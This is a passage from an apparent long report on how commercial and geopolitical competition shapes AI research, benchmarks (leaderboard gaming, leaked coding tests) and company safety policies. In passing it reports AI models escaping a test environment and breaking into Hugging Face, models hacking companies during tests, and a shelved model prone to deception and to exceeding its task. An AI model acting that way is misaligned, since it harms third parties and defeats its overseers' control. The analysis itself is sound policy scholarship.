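| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

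Companies studied accuracy at twice the rate universities did, but misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. This roughly fits Tsoy's model and Acemoglu's argument, since an invented fact annoys the customer who pays for the model, while a phishing message harms somebody else. But universities did hardly better than companies at studying flattery, persuasion and addiction, so a conflict of interest can't be the whole reason for the lack of research on these topics. Another likely cause is that only the companies can see how millions of people use their products.

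The numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The study also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks. Its data end in March 2025, before agents did so much of the companies' own research, so its finding of almost no work on agent safety may be out of date.

Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. These explanations are quite different. A researcher who sincerely expects a future model to be dangerous has good reason to test it before release, whatever the effect on sales. Counting papers can't settle whether companies have the wrong priorities, because that depends partly on which dangers are greatest.

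### Did researchers just follow what worked?

Perhaps researchers moved to large models because these gave better results, not because anyone steered them. They might have done the same in a world without technology companies. This view is quite plausible, because a field that prizes performance will adopt methods that perform well, whoever pays the salaries. Neural networks, for example, had been out of favour for decades, and researchers took them up after deeper networks brought sudden improvements in image recognition in 2011 and 2012.

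Which methods worked depended on the hardware and the budgets. If one method has had a thousand times the computing and engineering of another, its better results don't show that it is the better idea. The success of neural networks probably explains most of the general move to them. Money and hardware seem to explain more of what researchers abandoned, such as the directions that Ahmed's interviewees said they dropped because they could not compete. People may also prefer that explanation to admitting that an idea was failing.

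Better evidence could come from universities' shared computers. Canada's national research computing service has met only about 20% of the demand for graphics chips in recent years, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Researchers could compare applicants who just qualified for a large allocation with those who just missed one. If only those who missed out changed their topics, access to computing was steering them. If both groups moved towards large models at the same rate, the models' results probably persuaded them.

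Tracking researchers who leave universities for companies would give less convincing evidence, because some move after their interests have already changed. To help show the influence of hardware, developers of new methods could report results per arithmetic operation as well as per dollar of computing on existing chips. A method that did well per operation but badly per dollar may well be held back by existing chips, as in Hooker's hardware lottery, and would be worth trying on a different chip before researchers give it up.

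## How benchmarks turn rivalry into research targets

When AI researchers say that a method works, they usually mean that it scored well on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem to learn, a standard dataset split into training and test sets, a way of scoring, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, a model trains on one set of handwritten digits, and its score is the share of a second set that it recognises.

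Whoever picks a benchmark's task and scoring method greatly influences what everyone else works on. Researchers need good scores to publish. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies use coding scores to promote new models, and their customers use the same scores to decide what to buy.

### A contest in speech recognition

Benchmarks became central to AI because DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted a better way to tell what its funding was producing. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it gave large grants to a few elite AI laboratories and asked for little in return. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, recount that its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied on signs such as how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted. By the late 1980s, AI had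 failed to deliver on its promises, and most of the funding stopped.

In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had never seen. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also credits Fred Jelinek of IBM with developing it.

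Charles Wayne of DARPA ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written rules for interpreting speech, while the company BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recorded examples. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN narrowly won. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical method won easily. The contests settled a question that years of argument had not. In return, researchers let DARPA decide which problems mattered, and it chose ones with military or commercial uses.

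### From one score to one method

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning and then narrowed the field around it. At first, several kinds of methods could compete on accuracy, and researchers valued other qualities too. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Later, tables showing only accuracy replaced most of those plots, and researchers almost had to set a record score to publish at the main conferences.

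In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest competitor's. It was close in design to a network from 1989, but it ran on graphics chips and had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Larger networks then kept scoring better. According to Koch and Peterson, the safest career choice was to slightly improve the record-holding method.

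Koch and Peterson counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. The timing fits the argument that benchmarks contributed to this shift, but it can't show how much, because suitable chips, huge datasets and company money arrived in the same years. Koch and Peterson include these factors in their explanation.

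Benchmarks may have sped up the move to deep learning more than they caused it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that people changed their minds only after striking results on a test everybody understood. Wilson thinks the change might have taken many more years without ImageNet. The best argument for benchmarks is that they let a team with an unfashionable idea prove its critics wrong without first persuading them, and let the critics check the result on the same data.

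A field can still come to depend on too few tests. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues measured this in a 2021 study, discussed in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), using the Gini coefficient, economists' measure of income inequality. A coefficient of 0 would mean that researchers used every dataset equally often, and a value near 1 that almost all of them used the same one. The researchers found that work on particular tasks had become concentrated on fewer datasets. When that happens, an oddity in one dataset can mislead a whole line of research.

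### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. The press and the industry soon treated the ranking as a standard measure of who was ahead.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these comparisons. It found that the operators let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

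Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but chance in the voting makes its measured score equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A developer that submits the model once will get 1,200 on average. If it submits two copies and publishes the better score, it gets 1,190 only when both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the published score averages 1,205. With five copies, the average is about 1,209. A rival that submits a better model once, with a true score of 1,205, will on average have a lower published score than the developer that submitted five copies.

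Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, a gap wide enough to hold four other developers' models. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of direct comparisons, so a little luck can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that second gap may be real, since a developer that compares different versions may find one that people actually prefer. The paper's simulations are less useful, because one passage puts the benefit at about 100 points for ten versions and another puts it at about 50 points for twenty.

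Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw their model less often than others. The operators disputed the findings, arguing that any developer could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. That answers the charge of favouritism only if every developer knew about private testing, which Singh and colleagues doubt. Even then, scores would still be inflated, because a ranking with unlimited private entries partly measures which developers have the resources to submit the most. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time.

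Developers also receive the prompts that visitors type, and can train on them. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. They also trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. The version trained on 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, compared with 23.5% for the version trained on none. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

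### The test that leaked

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after engineers had screened the problems. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting its scores on the benchmark.

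OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. If all 82 are impossible and the benchmark's other 418 problems are fair, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

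A model can pass an unfair problem if it has already seen the answer. The problems and their fixes come from public code, which developers routinely use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the task's wording for some problems. This can happen without cheating, but a developer that carefully removes test questions from its training data will look worse than one that doesn't.

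Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs the test without internet access and deletes the code's later history so that models can't look up the human-written fix, but a model may still have learned the fix in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks. Models could pass some of these tasks with an incomplete repair because the tests were too weak.

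OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these audits, but it also competes on the tests and chooses which scores to report. Ganhotra proposes that nobody should trust a leaderboard unless its operators publish an audit trail consisting of their checks for faults and leaks, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner set of problems.

New benchmarks can also considerably change how models compare. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, asks models for larger software changes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) than in the previous version and judges them by stricter standards. Claude Opus 5.5 led the model SWE-2 by 4.6 percentage points on the previous version and by 21.6 on the new one. A customer who saw only the older scores would have thought the two models were almost equal.

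### Easy questions, asked many times

A customer can't tell from a record score on hard problems whether a model will get an easy one right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) set out to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, and only groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question.

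The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Small error rates add up quickly, since a model with a 99% chance of success on each of 16 independent tries would get them all right only 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. If companies compete on single tries, the last few errors hardly affect their ranking, even though those errors may be what matters most to a business that wants to automate a task.

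People make mistakes on these questions too. They got 90.8% of the original ones right, and nobody tested whether they could give 16 correct answers in a row. The way the researchers chose questions may also have favoured OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. Of the seven models used to find difficult questions, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the test may contain more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong.

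Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the questions private to keep them out of training data. That makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders can't check most of the result themselves and have to trust Google, which competes on the test. Whoever runs a benchmark has to choose between protecting more of the questions from leaks and letting others check more of the results.

### Few shared scores for safety

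Companies can compete publicly on safety only if they publish comparable results. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI recorded which benchmark scores developers had published for seven prominent models. It covered nine benchmarks for capability and nine for responsible AI, a category that includes safety, security, fairness and factual accuracy. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability scores but only 5 of the 63 for responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two responsible AI scores.

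Stanford HAI notes that the companies run their own safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that lets others compare models. Some qualities, such as fairness, are also hard to score in general, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital. Independent evaluators, too, concentrate on capability. As a result, developers can see at once when a rival's model writes better code, but have much more trouble seeing whether the rival has become more careful. A company that spends heavily on safety also has no simple number to show its customers.

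A popular safety ranking could direct some of the rivalry toward making models safer, though companies could game it in the same ways. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. If companies competed only on the ordinary rating, they could all improve it while their models remained easy to misuse.

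## How competition enters decisions inside AI companies

When a rival takes the lead on a benchmark or wins millions of users, executives have to decide whether to move up their own next release. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 put its rivals in this position and started the present AI boom. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

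Google had similar chatbots but had held them back. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". It later reported that internal slides described a "green lane" to speed products through fairness reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

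Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled staff who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior managers, who approved a limited launch. In both accounts, the reviewers did not make the final decision.

### From a rival's launch to a launch date

Executives sometimes admit that competition affects when they release products. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive in a post on X and added that "we will pull up some releases". Within a week, OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, and deep research, an agent that writes reports from web pages. Altman didn't say which releases OpenAI had moved up, and the company had already promised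 o3-mini for about that time. The post is good evidence that Altman intended to release some products sooner, but it doesn't show how much time OpenAI saved or what it gave up to do so.

Competition sometimes delays commercial projects rather than safety work. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on many benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Unnamed sources told reporters that some employees had asked for a delay to improve the model, which could mean making it safer or just more capable.

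Rivals' launch dates are public, but the time they spend on testing usually isn't, so executives tend to compare themselves with rivals on speed.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually clear rules about who settles a disagreement over a launch. This safety framework sets out which dangers OpenAI tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, OpenAI defines a High level of capability, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them even during development.

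At OpenAI, the person who answers for the company's market position also decides whether a model is safe enough to launch, unless the board steps in. A Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and can act without waiting for their advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

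OpenAI could also cut weeks from its testing without breaking the framework, which sets no minimum number of days. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, explaining that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It does slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by outside experts, only if the advisory group asks for it. It brings in independent evaluators when it thinks a launch warrants them and when they are "available and feasible".

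### Shorter tests and later reports

The best-known evidence that OpenAI cut its testing comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that competition had reduced the time testers had to examine new models from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

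A published document supports part of the story. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's o3 that month and disclosed that it had received access only three weeks before the release. That is longer than the "days" in the newspaper's account, but different testers may have had different deadlines. A shorter period also doesn't always mean fewer tests, because companies have automated many of them.

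Some tests, however, can't go faster. Anthropic (2026), in a post introducing a new version of its safety policy, described supporting a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in. If developers keep releasing models at this rate, their best evidence will be about older models.

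Late safety reports are easier to establish, since anyone can compare the dates. These are four cases from 2025.

| Model | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None planned at launch |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | About six weeks later |

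Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. The dates show how long the public used each model without being able to check its safety tests, but they don't show that either company skipped the tests or that a rival caused the delay. A company in a hurry might well launch a model before writing its report, but a company with too few people to write the report might do the same.

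In 2026, attention turned to models that companies were still using only internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He suggested that this might have contributed to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests.

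Chan, a named outsider, did not tie the claim to a specific case. But the companies confirmed the central fact. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Testers have a good reason to switch some safeguards off. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. That doesn't explain a lack of monitoring, because a company can still monitor the model during these tests.

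Monitoring uses computing power that a company short of chips could otherwise use for capability research. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

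Evidence about staffing is thinner. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) named four people with senior roles in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including Heidecke, but gave no reasons for their departures. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. His account is first-hand but gives only one side of the argument.

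### Standards that depend on rivals

A company's own rules can also depend on what its rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

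This clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, refusing them on ChatGPT prevents little harm. That argument is reasonable for misuse but poor for a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. A runaway model at another company wouldn't make one at OpenAI any less dangerous. The condition about overall risk should rule out lower safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

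The clause limits how far standards can fall, though perhaps not by much. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two careful companies both score 8. A third company then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards score 2. If the careful companies only have to stay above the third, both can drop to 3 without undercutting each other, and the least careful company would have set the standard for everyone.

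OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less noticed way. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gives this risk.

Anthropic had a similar escape clause before OpenAI did. A footnote in its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy also contained a firmer promise, dating from its first version, to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

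Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the stricter measures. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer contribute to making it safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

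Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the protections required at later levels may also be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

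A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous, or can't protect it from theft, has some reason to stop. These difficulties are serious, but they are reasons to drop the pledge only when combined with the argument about rivals. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Dafoe compared this process of anticipation to a wind tunnel.

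In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls even if only one developer slows down sharply, which casts some doubt on the idea that a lone pause could make the world less safe. But Gan's developers are all equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on the developer that pauses being more careful than those that overtake it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes that premise. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says Anthropic has always paid too little attention to the harm today's chatbots do and is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used as marketing.

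In place of the pledge, Anthropic set public goals that it grades itself on, and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has an appendix for these conditional commitments.

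Conditional promises of this kind can work if each company can see what the others are doing, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. But a company with many rivals can easily escape such a promise. If it has five relevant rivals and is 90% sure that each one is complying, it is only 59% sure that all five are, assuming the probabilities are independent.

### Scoring companies against their promises

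In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each commitment into specific actions and gives companies points for those they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

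The study measures disclosure more directly than behaviour. A company might guard its models well but decline to explain how, perhaps for security reasons. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company kept a promise, its rivals can't rely on that promise and have less reason to keep their own.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, runs a broader comparison called the AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range.

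These grades mostly reflect what the experts think a company should do, so a company can keep all its promises and still get a D. They are also matters of judgement, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is more convincing. All eight face strong competition, so competition alone can't explain why some do so much less than others.

### When OpenAI stopped

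Some decisions in 2026 went the other way. In July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed.

A larger pause followed in August. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.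 Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

The pause was narrower than the framework might suggest. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra training continue under stricter security. It confirmed the Critical rating in its *Path to Astra*, only after strengthening the model's protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, just 27 days after the first warning, and includes alignment tests by the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

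Still, OpenAI slowed part of its work for at least two weeks without waiting for Anthropic, its main rival. Axios reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI's delay was an exception to the account in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, where the former Treasury official Connor Martin describes both companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, with neither willing to slow down alone.

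The simplest explanation is that OpenAI now bore more of the danger itself. A model that can break out of its test environment threatens the company's own systems and reputation before it threatens anyone else's, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already embarrassed OpenAI. Employees may also have pushed for the pause. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. Losing researchers hurts a company in a race, so competition for talent could have favoured caution in this case.

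In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused again. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also covers the rules that followed. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises two of these rules. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if a model reaches the internet anyway. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

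On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons: the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones, and it was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

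The shelving is stronger evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned October launch. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the shelving may have delayed it by only weeks. A harder test of restraint would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

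### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to improve. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. If this works, it gives a company that warns about powerful AI a reason to build it, since a company that stayed out could not set an example for the others.

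In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the idea had partly worked. It published its first policy in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's came three months later, but Google DeepMind's took eight. Anthropic also says that some companies now use filters like its own against biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

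The dates alone can't show that Anthropic caused this. METR had been promoting the same kind of policy, and the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. By May 2024, sixteen companies had promised governments they would publish frameworks. The filters may also have a common cause, since around the same time, models at several companies became good enough at biology to worry their developers. More recent similarities could come from the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and Europe.

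There is direct evidence of copying on a smaller scale. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In the next footnote, it credited Meta with influencing the criteria it uses to choose which dangers to track. So companies do borrow from each other's policies, but Anthropic isn't the only source, and borrowing the format of a report takes little effort.

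Companies have been slower to copy practices that cost more or reveal more. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently all by Chinese developers. Only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent recently became the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of its model's most serious risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for AI legislation, so foreign examples are at most part of the explanation.

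METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share, so Anthropic's rivals did adopt the idea of a pledge to pause. Anthropic then removed its own unconditional pledge, six months before OpenAI cited its own framework as a reason to slow down work on Astra. Anthropic's example may have helped put that rule in OpenAI's framework. If so, the race to the top that Anthropic led still influenced OpenAI after Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge.

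### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cite the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Some signers were safety researchers, and others want AI to develop faster. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

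Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, when a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed the unconditional pledge.

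Anthropic doesn't deny that it is trying to build the technology it warns about, or that it dropped the pledge. The company and its critics disagree about what would happen if it stopped, and a count of signatures can't settle that. They also apply different standards, since the critics ask whether Anthropic is safe and the company replies that it is safer than most. The experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, which tied for the highest letter grade of any company.

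## How rivalry between states drives AI development

American AI companies usually have another American company in mind when they explain a launch date, but they often cite China when they argue about laws. Officials in Washington cite China too, and the United States and China have each given the other reasons to go faster. Rivalry between states is harder to restrain than rivalry between companies because no government can impose a common rule on both states.

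### How companies and governments reinforce each other

Rivalry between states drives AI development through a feedback loop. A government names a foreign rival and promises to beat it. Companies cite the same rival when they ask for money or oppose a rule, and the government grants some of what they want. The rival's government responds, and the first government and its companies then cite that response as well.

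The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and includes the claim that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging states from regulating AI and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan, citing it as a reason for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

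This overlap doesn't prove that OpenAI shaped the plan. The administration already favoured light regulation, and several of its AI officials came from technology companies or the firms that invest in them.

Opponents of particular laws have used the same argument. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, supporters ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

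The US Defense Department's request for AI funding also rose, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI, which had lobbied for a bigger military AI budget to counter China, won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.

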